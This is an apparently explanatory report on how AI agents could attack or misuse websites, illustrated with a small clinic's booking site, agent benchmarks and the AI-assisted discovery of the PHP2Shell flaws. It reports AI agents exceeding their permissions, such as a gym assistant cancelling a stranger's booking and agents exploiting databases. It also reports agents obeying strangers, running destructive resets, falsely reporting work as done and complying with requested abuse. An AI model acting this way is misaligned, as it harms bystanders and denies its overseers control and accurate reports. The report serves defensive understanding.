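# What an AI system would need to manipulate the software and online platforms people depend on

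## What counts as manipulating a digital system, and what normally prevents it

People book doctors, pay bills, file taxes and do their jobs through software that runs on remote computers. Each service depends on its programs, the companies and volunteers who update them, and the accounts of the people who log in. Computer security tries to keep these systems doing what their owners and users intend. For most of the field's history, attackers were people who used fairly simple programs to speed up their work. Since about 2023, developers have been building AI systems that can operate software by themselves. Such a system could take over much of an attacker's work, or cause similar damage while working for an honest user.

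Manipulating a digital system means making it act against the intentions of its owners or users. Official definitions tend to be narrower. The *Glossary* (2020) of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines a "compromise" as a violation of a system's security policy in which someone discloses, alters or destroys sensitive information without authorisation. A thousand fake restaurant reviews would probably not qualify, because each one arrives through the public form and discloses no sensitive information, but they could still make a review site recommend a restaurant that nobody liked. Owners and users can also want different things, as when a subscription service hides its cancel button, and the broader definition does not settle whose intentions count. Most attacks are easier to judge because neither owners nor users would agree to them.

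Software can operate automatically without manipulating anything, as when search engines read websites, banks' computers exchange payment orders, and scheduled scripts make backups at night. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, point out that older automation, such as trading bots and ad-buying platforms, worked toward fixed objectives within a range of actions that people had set in advance. When such a program was designed, an observer could list most of what it might do and how it might fail. Nobody can write that list for an AI agent, because the agent picks its tools and works out the intermediate steps as it goes.

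An AI agent is a language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) that uses tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a command line in a loop, acting, seeing the result and acting again. The US standards agency NIST gives a similar description in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026): at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the software that gives the model its tools. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) treats being an agent as a matter of degree, which rises with the complexity of the goal and of the surroundings, with the system's freedom to make and change its own plan, and with how directly it acts. A system that plans and carries out a whole intrusion after one instruction scores high on all of these, while a chatbot that advises a hacker scores low on direct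 action. An agent is not necessarily a manipulator, since it may only be automating a task such as booking a dentist at its user's request, and even a ten-line script can manipulate a platform by posting false reviews.

### A clinic and its website

A small clinic might have two doctors, a receptionist and a website where patients book appointments. Each patient has an account, which is a record that distinguishes one user from another. An account's permissions determine what its user may do. A patient may see and cancel her own bookings, the receptionist may cancel anyone's, and an administrator may change the site itself. To use an account, someone must present a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves who they are. Programs use credentials too, such as the site's key for the service that texts reminders to patients. The clinic also depends on platforms, such as the map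 service where patients rate their doctors. A platform is a service where many people and businesses deal with one another under the operator's rules.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let someone do what its designers meant to forbid. For example, the developer might make the site check that visitors have logged in before they can cancel an appointment, but forget to make it check that the appointment is theirs. NIST's glossary defines the term more broadly to include weak procedures and internal controls, and it covers weaknesses triggered by accident as well as those exploited on purpose. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability to gain unauthorised access or control, such as a way to cancel a stranger's appointment. The fix, or patch, is a new version of the software that includes the missing check.

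A zero-day is a vulnerability with no fix yet, while an n-day has a published fix that not everyone has installed. The patch window is the time between when a fix is published and when it is installed on a given machine. At a clinic whose technician comes once a week, it can easily last a week.

### Six routes and the assumptions behind them

The clinic's protections rely on security assumptions, which are things that must be true of attackers, users or software for the protections to work. An AI system could reach the clinic by at least six routes, which require different abilities and defeat different assumptions.

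| Route | What the AI system must be able to do | Security assumption that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Working the website's screens as a patient would | Read pages, fill in forms, recover from errors and keep to a task over many steps | An account stands for a person |
| Exploiting a flaw in the booking software | Find a vulnerability, or study a published one, and build a working exploit before the clinic installs the fix | Skilled attackers are scarce; fixes arrive before attacks |
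| Using the receptionist's stolen login to go deeper | Obtain a credential, recognise what it opens and move on to other machines and accounts | A valid login means the right person |
| Altering a package that the website installs | Gain a maintainer's access or trust and insert code that reviewers miss | Published code is what its maintainers intended |
| Steering the AI assistant that staff use | Put text where the assistant will read it, in words that the assistant follows | Software does not obey data as instruction |
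| Flooding the clinic with false accounts, bookings or reviews | Create and run many accounts that pass for different people | An account stands for a person |

A computer-use agent is an AI agent that operates ordinary programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard, or through a browser, which requires no break-in. With a patient's login, it could check for cancelled appointments every minute of the night. The clinic's rules may not mention this, because no patient would do it. Tang and Saadé describe identity on the internet as largely "account-centric", meaning that services record actions against credentials, network addresses and sessions, and infer the person from those. An agent may log in once and then perform thousands of actions, perhaps on behalf of several people.

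Sybil accounts are multiple accounts that one party runs and presents as different people. Someone with four hundred of them can get around a limit of one booking per patient. North Korean IT workers have created fictitious accounts on a large scale to gain access to commercial AI models, according to Google findings reported by the Romanian news site DCNews in *Hackerii folosesc sisteme autonome de inteligență artificială pentru atacuri în masă*. This is evidence of demand for false identities, but not that AI systems created them.

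Small sites have also relied, mostly without knowing it, on the scarcity of skilled attackers. Finding a flaw in the clinic's booking software might take a competent attacker days, and the clinic holds little worth that much time. If agents supply the skill, small sites lose this protection. Agents were far from supplying it in 2024. At the workshop behind their report, Toner and colleagues asked one to reserve a library book, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. In September 2026 Google's threat researchers had still not seen attackers use fully autonomous pipelines against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). The Business Times' *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100* describes a campaign a month later in which agents broke into company websites for a hacker who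 did almost none of the work. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, which sells cybersecurity services, says in Mint's *AI hacks are coming thick and fast and overwhelming the internet* that his company has found both advanced and "very unsophisticated" attackers using such tools.

A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Google wrote in November 2026 that attackers increasingly use language models to automate the comparison of patched and unpatched software, and so turn n-days into attacks quickly (quoted in The Blaze's *Google and FBI warn the public*, 2026). The clinic's week in the patch window was tolerable partly because this comparison used to be slow. Mint reports that in October 2026 researchers uncovered bugs that could have allowed the takeover of as many as 70% of the world's websites, and that hackers were trying to use them while owners were still patching. The National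 Security Agency and the FBI told companies that could not patch immediately to take their websites offline, which for a clinic would mean no online bookings. Some government-run sites in Canada, Belgium, France and the Netherlands did go offline.

An intruder who logs in as somebody else doesn't need a software flaw. If a receptionist's password leaks and the site asks for nothing more, it cannot distinguish the thief from the receptionist. Her account then serves as a foothold, the first machine or account an intruder controls inside an organisation. Moving from a foothold to other machines and accounts in the same organisation, such as from the calendar to the billing system, is called lateral movement. Stolen credentials are not hard to obtain. Help Net Security describes one exposed server whose operator was managing more than 23,800 harvested secrets, including keys for cloud and AI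 services. AI agents also carry credentials. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that a thief with an agent's key can act under a trusted identity and evade audit controls.

Much of the clinic's website is made of packages, which are bundles of ready-made code that other people publish and maintain. The site may install new versions without anyone at the clinic reading them. The software supply chain consists of the maintainers, packages, build systems and suppliers through which code reaches its users. An attacker who alters one popular package can reach every site that installs it. DCNews reports that a group known as TeamPCP planted backdoors (hidden ways in) in tools that AI coding assistants use, and tampered with the descriptions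 of open-source packages so that the assistants would recommend malicious code to programmers. The attack combined two of the clinic's routes, altering code and misleading an assistant.

Staff at the clinic might use an AI assistant to summarise the notes that patients type when they book. In a prompt injection, someone puts text where an AI assistant will read it, worded so that the assistant obeys it as an instruction. A patient's note could ask for other patients' details. This resembles SQL injection, in which a visitor to older software types database commands into a form. Programmers learned to prevent that by keeping commands and data apart. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the six agencies, warns against relying on the resemblance, because current language models "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions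 and data". The assumption that software keeps the two apart therefore already fails, even without a stronger attacker. The clinic has to protect itself chiefly by limiting what the assistant has permission to do.

### Where the harm starts

Suppose a booking disappears from the clinic's calendar. The log shows that a logged-in account cancelled it, but the entry could look the same in three different cases.

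An AI system may manipulate a digital system because a person directed it to. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated such a case in the second quarter of 2026. According to Help Net Security, an intruder compromised one organisation's cloud systems, then used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions to plan, build and run a campaign against other organisations. The campaign collected thousands of credentials in under six hours. The AI managed the scanning for vulnerabilities and handled errors as they came up, but it was pursuing the intruder's aim throughout. NIST treats such misuse as separate from the security of agents themselves, and its 2026 request did not invite general comments on misuse.

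An honest user may also set an ordinary task that the agent pursues by forbidden means. This happened at an Australian gym, in a case much like the clinic's. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports that a man's AI assistant found a security flaw in the gym's booking system and used it to book him into classes months beyond the normal limit. When he then asked it to move him up a waiting list, the assistant discovered that the system let users cancel each other's reservations, and it removed a stranger from the list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added in a notice of 11 August that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it.

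The directorate classes the episode as specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves the objective but conflicts with what the user meant. The six agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates to avoid restarts. OpenAI's models were also working on an assigned test when they got into the AI platform Hugging Face, an intrusion that the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) had described in July. The directorate was relaying an ABC News report about the gym, and a single case doesn't show how often such things happen. If the report is right, though, this kind of harm can occur without a malicious user or an outside attacker.

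The remaining possibility is that an outsider steered an AI system belonging to someone else. For example, the clinic's assistant cancels one patient's booking because a note from another patient contained an instruction to do so. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy", where somebody with few permissions gets an agent with many to act for them. The six agencies imagine a procurement agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. A criminal who compromises one minor tool in its workflow inherits all that access, and can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. NIST also lists models with a deliberately planted backdoor, in which case the outsider tampered with the model before the clinic installed the assistant.

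The remedy for the vanished booking depends on which of these happened. If a person is directing the attack, the AI provider can cut that person off, as Google did with a China-linked espionage group that was using its Gemini model to design an automated attack framework. In the Australian gym-goer's case, the better remedy was to give his assistant narrower permissions, or require a human check before it changed other people's bookings, rather than to cut him off. This is roughly what the directorate recommends. If an outsider's note caused the cancellation, the clinic would do better to remove the assistant's ability to cancel anything.

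Some cases are hard to classify. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. A person is directing the AI, but the agent belongs to the employer and the insider has no right to give it that order.

### Capability, access and intent

The claim that an AI system "could hack a clinic" combines several questions. One is about capability, meaning what the system can do when it has the chance. Researchers often test this in a cyber range, a simulated network for trying out multi-step attacks. In April 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) summarised one such assessment, by the UK's AI Security Institute, of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. The institute found that Mythos was the first model to chain individual cyber tasks into an end-to-end intrusion without help. On some runs it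 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. The directorate described this as a meaningful gain "with limits". The result does not show whether the model could gain access to any particular clinic's systems.

Access covers the tools, network connections, credentials and permissions a system has, and the computing power it runs on. Attackers first need access to a capable model, and Google's researchers name the cost of premium models and computing as one of the main barriers. Some attackers steal computing power instead. DCNews reports a case from April 2026 in which intruders took over an organisation's cloud systems to run powerful AI processors at the victim's expense. Owners also often give a system more access than its job requires. The six agencies mention a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

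Intent means whose purpose an action serves. The word has its usual meaning for a person, but for an AI system it can mean the objective that its instructions and training lead it to pursue, without any claim about an inner life. An AI system can do harm without anyone's ill will, as the gym case suggests, and it may not need much skill if it has wide access. A mediocre assistant with full access to the clinic's mailbox could do more damage than a brilliant one that can only read the opening hours.

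## Operating ordinary software through its screens and interfaces

A patient who wants an earlier appointment could ask a computer-use agent to book it on the clinic's website. The agent first captures the page, usually as a screenshot. Some agents also read the page's underlying structure, which lists its headings, boxes and buttons with their labels. The language model uses the patient's request and the current page to choose the next step, then produces a command, such as clicking at a certain point or typing a date. Ordinary software carries out the command as if it came from a mouse or keyboard. The agent then takes another screenshot to check the result and repeats the process.

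The screen can change between an agent's screenshot and its click. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) tested agents on a hotel-booking page where a promotional pop-up kept moving. The close button was visible in the screenshot but had moved by the time the click arrived. People close such pop-ups easily. Agents also spent little of their activity recovering from errors and repairing them, less than 7% for every model analysed.

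An agent can often operate software without using the screen. Many services have an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send another a structured request, such as an instruction to cancel a numbered booking, and receive a structured answer. An agent may also be able to run commands or edit a document's file directly. A single request can replace a dozen clicks and avoids the risk of misclicking. But an agent can use an API only if a developer has built one and lets the agent use it, whereas working through the screen is an option for almost any software a person can operate, including a clinic's fifteen-year-old billing program.

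The two methods produced different mistakes in Yuan and colleagues' tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used code, APIs and files for 78% of its activity, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 split its activity about evenly between those and the screen. GPT-5.5 needed about 150 actions per task, against nearly 600 for Opus 4.7. On a task about purchase orders, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval recorded in another program. Opus 4.7 finished more tasks overall (18.2% against 13.0%), but the models differ in many other ways, so this may have had little to do with the choice of method. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a system that combines the methods and can both use the mouse and keyboard and run commands on the same machine.

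### How much of a job agents can finish

OSWorld 2.0 is a set of 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. One task is to file an expense claim. The agent must read the employer's guidelines, find receipts in a mailbox, match them to bank charges, take account of an email that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. When the agent stops, a program checks the final state of the files and websites against a list of checkpoints, about 27 per task.

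The researchers report two scores. The all-or-nothing score is the share of tasks on which an agent passes every checkpoint, and the partial score is the average share of checkpoints it passes. An agent that passed 20 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 74% without completing any. At publication in June 2026, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, but none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

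OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a partial score of 72.6% for the model on OSWorld 2.0. The closest figure from June is 54.8%; comparing Astra's score with 20.6% would overstate the improvement. Even the two partial scores are not closely comparable, because OpenAI used a later release of the tasks and only the subset that works without internet access. Its table gives no full-completion rate for Astra. Trackers also emphasise different scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation, charts full completion, while the leaderboard site Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score.

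Full-completion rates have risen since June, though it is hard to tell by how much. The highest rate Steel.dev listed in late November 2026 was 41.7%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but Anthropic had modified both the tasks and the grading. Such differences seem to affect scores. An older model, Claude Opus 5, completed 39.6% of the tasks in Anthropic's table, as reproduced by the software company Vellum, but only 31.4% when Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark, ran it. Meta reports 32.0% for its Muse Spark 1.3. The best agents therefore probably finish about a third of these tasks under conditions close to the original ones.

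An agent that fails at two jobs out of three is a poor replacement for an office worker, but it could still threaten the clinic, because booking or cancelling an appointment takes only a few minutes. On an older version of the benchmark, whose tasks take a person about two minutes, the best agent succeeds 90.2% of the time, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). Someone abusing a website can also try again after a failure, whereas an employee's expense claim has to be correct when it is submitted.

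### Telling agents from people

Websites have long relied on the security assumption that automation "looks and behaves differently from humans" (Wolffarth, 2025, *Browser Agents Are Racing Ahead. Their Safety Isn't*). A CAPTCHA tests for this difference directly by setting a task that is easy for people but hard for programs, such as reading distorted letters or sliding a puzzle piece into place. Behaviour-based detection works in the background, where code on the page may record how the mouse moves, how quickly the visitor types and what kind of device and browser they have. The detection service combines these signals with the history of the visitor's network address, and blocks suspicious visitors or shows them a CAPTCHA. This easily catches a simple script that fills in a form in a twentieth of a second without moving the mouse.

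A computer-use agent is harder to catch. Its model can read images, so it may be able to solve the puzzle. If it runs in the patient's own browser, it also uses her device, network address and login. Wolffarth, a manager at the CAPTCHA and bot-detection company hCaptcha, adds that agents' mouse and keyboard patterns resemble a person's. *The AI Browser Revolution*, from Kasada, which also sells bot detection, describes a test in which a language model got past several kinds of CAPTCHA when given instructions in plain English.

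Yet Kasada also reports that models from different developers leave distinguishable patterns in their traffic, and hCaptcha's *Browser Agent Safety is an Afterthought for Vendors* (2025) claims that the company's product detects all common browser agents. Both companies profit if customers believe that agents are dangerous and that detection works, so independent tests would be better evidence than either claim. OSWorld 2.0 can't provide that evidence because Yuan and colleagues built their own copies of websites, partly to avoid being blocked as bots. A high score therefore doesn't show that an agent could get past a live site's defences.

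Even if the clinic could detect every agent, it wouldn't know which ones to block, because many will be booking ordinary appointments for real patients. Wolffarth recommends judging whether the visit as a whole resembles somebody solving a problem or a tool searching methodically for weaknesses. He also recommends closer checks on password resets and payments, where a mistake does more harm.

### What browser agents do when asked, and when not asked

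Wolffarth's article summarises a study that hCaptcha carried out in October 2025. Testers asked five browser agents to attempt 20 common kinds of abuse, including opening multiple accounts, testing lists of card numbers and impersonating a customer to a support desk. They first made each request in plain English, then rephrased it if the agent refused, and finally tried very basic tricks such as encoding the text. The company left out cases that did not apply to an agent.

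| Agent | Cases counted | Completed | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | 19 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Computer Use | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Gemini Computer Use | 16 | 14 | 0 |
| Manus AI | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Perplexity Comet | 18 | 15 | 2 |

The agents completed 81 of 89 cases and refused two. Several reset another person's password, sometimes when the tester had only claimed to have permission. The exact counts may be unreliable because the columns of hCaptcha's full table do not add up. For example, it lists Claude as completing all 18 cases but also as lacking a necessary feature in three. The models are also more than a year old.

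The testers requested the abuse, so these numbers show how readily agents complied, but they are little evidence of how agents behave on ordinary errands. In the closest case to unrequested abuse, a tester asked Perplexity's Comet for hidden data, and it chose SQL injection without being told to. A test by Truffle Security may bear more directly on errands. *Protect Your Website*, a post on the freelancing site Contra, says that Claude Opus broke into a database to complete its task in 70% of 1,800 runs after coming across a vulnerability. The post summarizes the test second-hand and doesn't describe the tasks, so the figure is weak evidence about what agents usually do.

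Yuan and colleagues provide better evidence because their tasks were everyday office work. They examined 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. In about 33% of the runs, the agent bypassed the interface a user would see, and in about 14% it extracted hidden information from a program. Some of this may have been harmless, since an agent that reads a page's data through the browser may learn nothing its user couldn't. Other shortcuts and oversights were plainly bad. One agent published a project with a secret key in one of its files, and another kept force-closing an office program and ignoring its warnings about recovering documents.

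Newer models may be more careful. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra misbehaved in 2.4% of cases on an internal computer-use safety test that OpenAI designed, compared with 22.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 11.5% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI selected the tasks to provoke misbehaviour, so everyday rates are probably lower.

### Agents with a mailbox and a command line

In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents much wider access than a browser in a study called *Agents of Chaos*. They set up the agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging. Four agents used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account, stored files and access to the chat service Discord. Each also had an unrestricted shell, a command line that can run any program on the machine,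 and some had administrator rights. Each agent had an owner, but other people could write to it too. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

The researchers describe eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and used computing resources without limit. Some passed unsafe practices on to other agents. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the machine showed that it had not.

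In the first case, a researcher who did not own the agent Ash asked it to keep a fictional password secret. After Ash revealed that the secret existed, she asked it to delete the email containing the password, but it had no tool for deleting emails. When she kept pressing, it suggested resetting its whole email account, asked her to confirm, and went ahead. Its owner had not approved any of this. The reset cut off Ash's access to the owner's mail setup, and Ash never properly verified that the secret was gone.

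Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, and did not estimate how often they do. Twenty people trying to break six agents will find more failures than ordinary users would. The researchers also disregarded OpenClaw's security advice, which says that untrusted people should not have direct access to an agent's chat channels. The agents showed little independence, since people started most of their actions and had to help a lot with setting up the email accounts. When told to check their email and respond when appropriate, agents repeatedly answered the same messages until the researchers restricted them to unread ones. The study is good evidence that a careless set-up is dangerous, but much weaker evidence about agents with narrow permissions.

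### Skill and permission

The main reply to worries about computer-use agents is that skill at using software gives an agent no authority. The clinic's server checks each request against the permissions of the account that sent it, however skilled the user is. A patient's agent can cancel her appointment, but it can't open another patient's notes unless the site has a flaw. On this view, a better agent only speeds up what the patient could already do. The reply is convincing where permissions are narrow and the server enforces them.

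Permissions are often wide, though. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenClaw has default access to all the files, credentials and services on a personal computer. An agent in a browser may be able to use every site where its user is logged in. Browsers normally keep sites apart, so a page from one site can't read the user's bank statement on another. But agents often have to work across these boundaries to do their jobs, as Lee, Keum and colleagues point out in *Site Isolation is Dead*.

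Browser agents differ in what they can read and do. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) found that ChatGPT Atlas could read everything on a page, including content embedded from other sites, while the agent in Microsoft's Edge did not seem to detect embedded content. Claude for Chrome would act on a page when asked, but Firefox's agent apparently could not. The ability to act makes an agent more useful, but it also increases the harm a prompt injection can do.

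Narrow permissions don't help much if the agent becomes a confused deputy, as Ash did when it reset its email account at a stranger's request. The server accepted the reset because Ash sent it from the right account.

Some permissions were also tolerable only because people rarely used them fully. The Australian gym's booking system reportedly let members cancel one another's reservations, which may have caused little trouble before an AI assistant tried it. Tang and Saadé recommend that an agent's authorisation depend on its behaviour and the surrounding risks, and be revocable at any time. The clinic could then let an agent make bookings and cut it off if it began cancelling other people's. The clinic would first have to recognise which visitors are agents to avoid restricting its human patients too.

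## Finding flaws in widely used software

A flaw that exposes the clinic's patients may be in software the clinic's developer didn't write. The site may well run on PHP, a programming language that web servers use to assemble pages. Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* cites an estimate that roughly 69% of websites with an identifiable server-side language use PHP. A flaw in PHP can expose all of them, including those whose own code is sound.

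The simplest way to look for flaws is fuzzing, which means automatically feeding a program huge numbers of random or damaged inputs and recording which ones crash it. A fuzzer might send the clinic's booking form a date forty thousand digits long. It can run all night and requires no understanding of the code, but it usually misses flaws that don't cause a crash. If the site lets one patient cancel another's appointment, the page loads normally, so the fuzzer records nothing. Automated code analysis searches the source code, without running it, for patterns known to be dangerous, such as those that allow SQL injection. It covers a large program quickly, but it raises many false alarms and misses flaws that fit no known pattern.

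Experts look for flaws by reading code and asking what its author took for granted. A specialist might notice that a booking site's cancellation page accepts any booking number without checking whose it is, then test whether entering somebody else's number cancels their booking. This method can uncover almost any kind of flaw, but few people are good at it, and a large program can have millions of lines of code.

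An AI agent can work much as the specialist does. It reads part of the code, forms a hypothesis about how the code could fail, writes and runs a small test, then revises or drops the hypothesis based on the result. It can also run a fuzzer or a code analyser. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), these older tools are best at finding crashes and unsafe handling of input, whereas language models are good at detecting when a security rule contradicts one of its own exceptions. The group adds that models still struggle with the complicated permission systems of large companies.

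Searching widely used software for flaws can be cheap. In July 2026 a researcher at a security company had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra search the source code of WordPress, which runs many blogs and small-business sites. The model found an SQL injection and developed it into a way to run commands of its choice on somebody else's server, known as remote code execution (RCE). Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours* puts the cost at about $25. Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a flaw like this, according to the researcher's own account, Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026). But the $25 doesn't include the expertise of the researcher, who chose the target, specified what kind of attack to look for, and told the model to use up to four agents for at least six hours.

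### PHP2Shell

PHP2Shell is the nickname for the two PHP flaws behind the rush to patch websites in October 2026. A PHP process handles visitors' requests one after another. If a request needs more memory than the server allows, PHP abandons it and jumps to its clean-up routine. The first flaw is that, if this happens while PHP is still preparing its data, the clean-up routine treats the half-finished data as complete. The second is that remnants of an abandoned request can remain, and the next request uses them as its own. An attacker who arranges these failures carefully can read passwords from the server's memory or run commands on the server without logging in. The PHP project's *News Archive* (2026) warns that on one common type of server the attack works before any of the website's code runs. Even flawless website code would therefore not prevent the attack on such a server.

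PHP's developers had seen signs of the problem two years earlier. In 2024 the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language, had outside experts audit PHP's core. The foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) reports that the auditors praised the code's quality and that the developers dealt with every issue they identified. While working on those issues, a developer noticed that running out of memory could leave PHP in a bad state. The auditors had not listed this, and nobody knew how to exploit it, so the developers put clearer problems first. @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026), which summarises the foundation's post-mortem, says that the proposed repairs also had serious drawbacks: some could have broken existing programs or made it easier to take sites offline, and others required changes to extensions that outsiders maintain. The security team wanted consensus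 and could not agree on a repair. The foundation has since called this a "structural failure" and is introducing majority votes for such decisions.

Postponing the repair may have seemed reasonable. Security teams usually know of more weaknesses than they have time to fix, and they rank them partly by whether anyone could exploit them. According to The Vanguard USA, Sagi Tzadik, a researcher at the Google-owned security company Wiz, told WIRED that the bug went unaddressed because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one". The developers assumed they could safely leave a flaw that no human could practically exploit.

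On 30 July 2026, the security company Calif began auditing PHP with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Calif's timeline, reported in Okdiario's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje* (2026), its researcher Ryan Austin found several possible attacks on 1 August. Calif reported the first flaw on 11 August and sent a demonstration on 14 August, which the PHP team confirmed worked the next day. OpenAI's researchers independently traced the problem to the same cause on 11 August. Calif says it took control of test copies of WordPress and two other popular website programs, Drupal and Joomla, without logging in.

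Wiz found the flaws by accident. Tzadik had asked an AI agent to check whether a known WordPress weakness would also work against Drupal. Eight hours later the agent reported that it did not, but that it had come across a problem in PHP. According to a TIME account summarised in UA.News' *AI found a longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*, Tzadik first assumed that the model was wrong, and his colleagues then needed several days to understand and reproduce the flaw. The dates conflict. TIME places Tzadik's request in early August, but according to Wiz's timeline, the company found its first flaw on 19 August and reported it on 24 August.

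It is unclear how much the AI models contributed. Qazinform's *AI uncovers critical flaws in software powering much of the web* reports Wiz's claim that one researcher did in a week what would have taken "a world-class team" months. Austin, by contrast, says he used no models or tools that are hard to get, and he warns that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts". Daniel Card, a security consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, points out that a person decided where to look. Nobody gave an equally skilled team the same audit without AI, so the only figure for the speed-up is Wiz's own estimate, and Wiz sells security products. Still, skilled people knew of the weakness for two years without finding a way to exploit it, and researchers using AI found one within days.

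### The repair and the leak

The repair took more than two months from Calif's first report. OpenAI attributes the delay to the major changes needed in PHP's engine, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). About fifteen people worked on the repair and were in touch almost daily for several weeks. The scope of the repair also kept changing as Wiz and then OpenAI reported further ways to reach the flaws, the last on 18 September. AI tools helped to check reports and reproduce attacks, while people judged the reports and decided on the repair.

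The PHP team planned to publish the fix on 22 October, but on the afternoon of 20 October the flaws' reference numbers began circulating on forums, along with an exaggerated severity score of 10.0 (the real score was 9.2). Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that a self-employed consultant who had posted them later apologised, explaining that a contact had said there was no embargo. The PHP team brought the release forward by a day. About half an hour later, Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working, and copies spread after the company deleted it. On the morning of 21 October, the software company Chainguard, which had received the fix in advance, released software containing it more than six hours early, so attackers could study the change before most owners could install it. Chainguard's co-founder Dan Lorenc has defended the decision,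 saying he consulted several researchers first.

Attempts to use the flaws had already begun. Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, from a company that filters and delivers web traffic, dates the first request from a tool named after the flaws to 03:59 UTC on 21 October, ten hours before the official release. Cloudflare, which does similar work for far more sites, had switched on protective filters for all its customers about an hour earlier, according to its post, reproduced in French in *Cloudflare détecte des millions de tentatives d'exploitation*. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said the company saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and millions by late that evening. These counts include a lot of activity that wasn't criminal. Fastly stored about 250,000 requests from PHP2Shell-branded tools up to midday on 22 October, and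 the senders labelled about a third of that traffic as defensive, though an attacker can use the same label.

Britain took 32 government services offline while their operators installed the fix, largely as a precaution, according to its cybersecurity minister. Protos reports closures in Finland, and The Straits Times' *Cloudflare sees millions of exploit attempts after PHP disclosure* reports that Japan's Finance Ministry and the bank Mitsubishi UFJ suspended some online services. The Australian Signals Directorate also took down the website that carried its advice on the problem. Defenders caused these outages deliberately, and none is evidence of a successful attack.

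Some sites will never get an official fix. The PHP project released full updates for version 8.2 and later, minimal source-code fixes for versions 7.4 to 8.1, and nothing for versions 5.3 to 7.3. Protos reports that 27% of PHP sites still run some version of PHP 7 and 7.7% run PHP 5, and cites an estimate that more than 800,000 internet hosts run a branch too old for any fix. Others can sometimes supply fixes. The French hosting company OVHcloud wrote its own for the eight unsupported versions it offers, and says in *php2shell* that every site on its shared plans is protected. A clinic that runs its own old server, unlike one on those plans, would have to notice the problem and find somebody to fix it.

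### Whether the attacks succeeded

Claims about the success of the attacks conflict, partly because they concern different dates and different kinds of evidence. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* reports that Amazon recorded attempted attacks about four days before disclosure. The reference numbers had not yet leaked. Amazon doesn't know how those attackers learned of the flaws, according to Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026). They may have found the flaws themselves, or someone who knew about the repair may have revealed them.

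The Guardian reported on 22 October that Amazon considered the flaws "now being broadly exploited in the wild", while Austin said that exploitation did not yet look widespread. On 23 October the PHP Foundation's director, Elizabeth Barron, said in an interview published in The Straits Times (*PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with only 1 full-time staff member, director says*) that she had no evidence of successful attacks before disclosure or on patched sites. Her statement did not cover unpatched sites after disclosure. WIRED reported more broadly on 24 October that the foundation had seen no successful exploitation at all.

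Attacks soon succeeded on machines that people had set up as targets. Adel Karimi of the AI search company Perplexity recorded attackers running code on his honeypots, which are decoy servers used to study attacks. On 25 October somebody broke into a deliberately unpatched server about 19 hours after its owner had offered a Bitcoin prize for doing so, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bitcoin reward offered to anyone who could break into an unpatched server*. As of 26 October, Hacktron still found no convincing public evidence of successful attacks on a large scale. CISA added both flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities, apparently on 27 October, without naming any victims. Around three weeks after the patch, ITPro reported a handful of confirmed break-ins, mostly through Palo Alto firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet.

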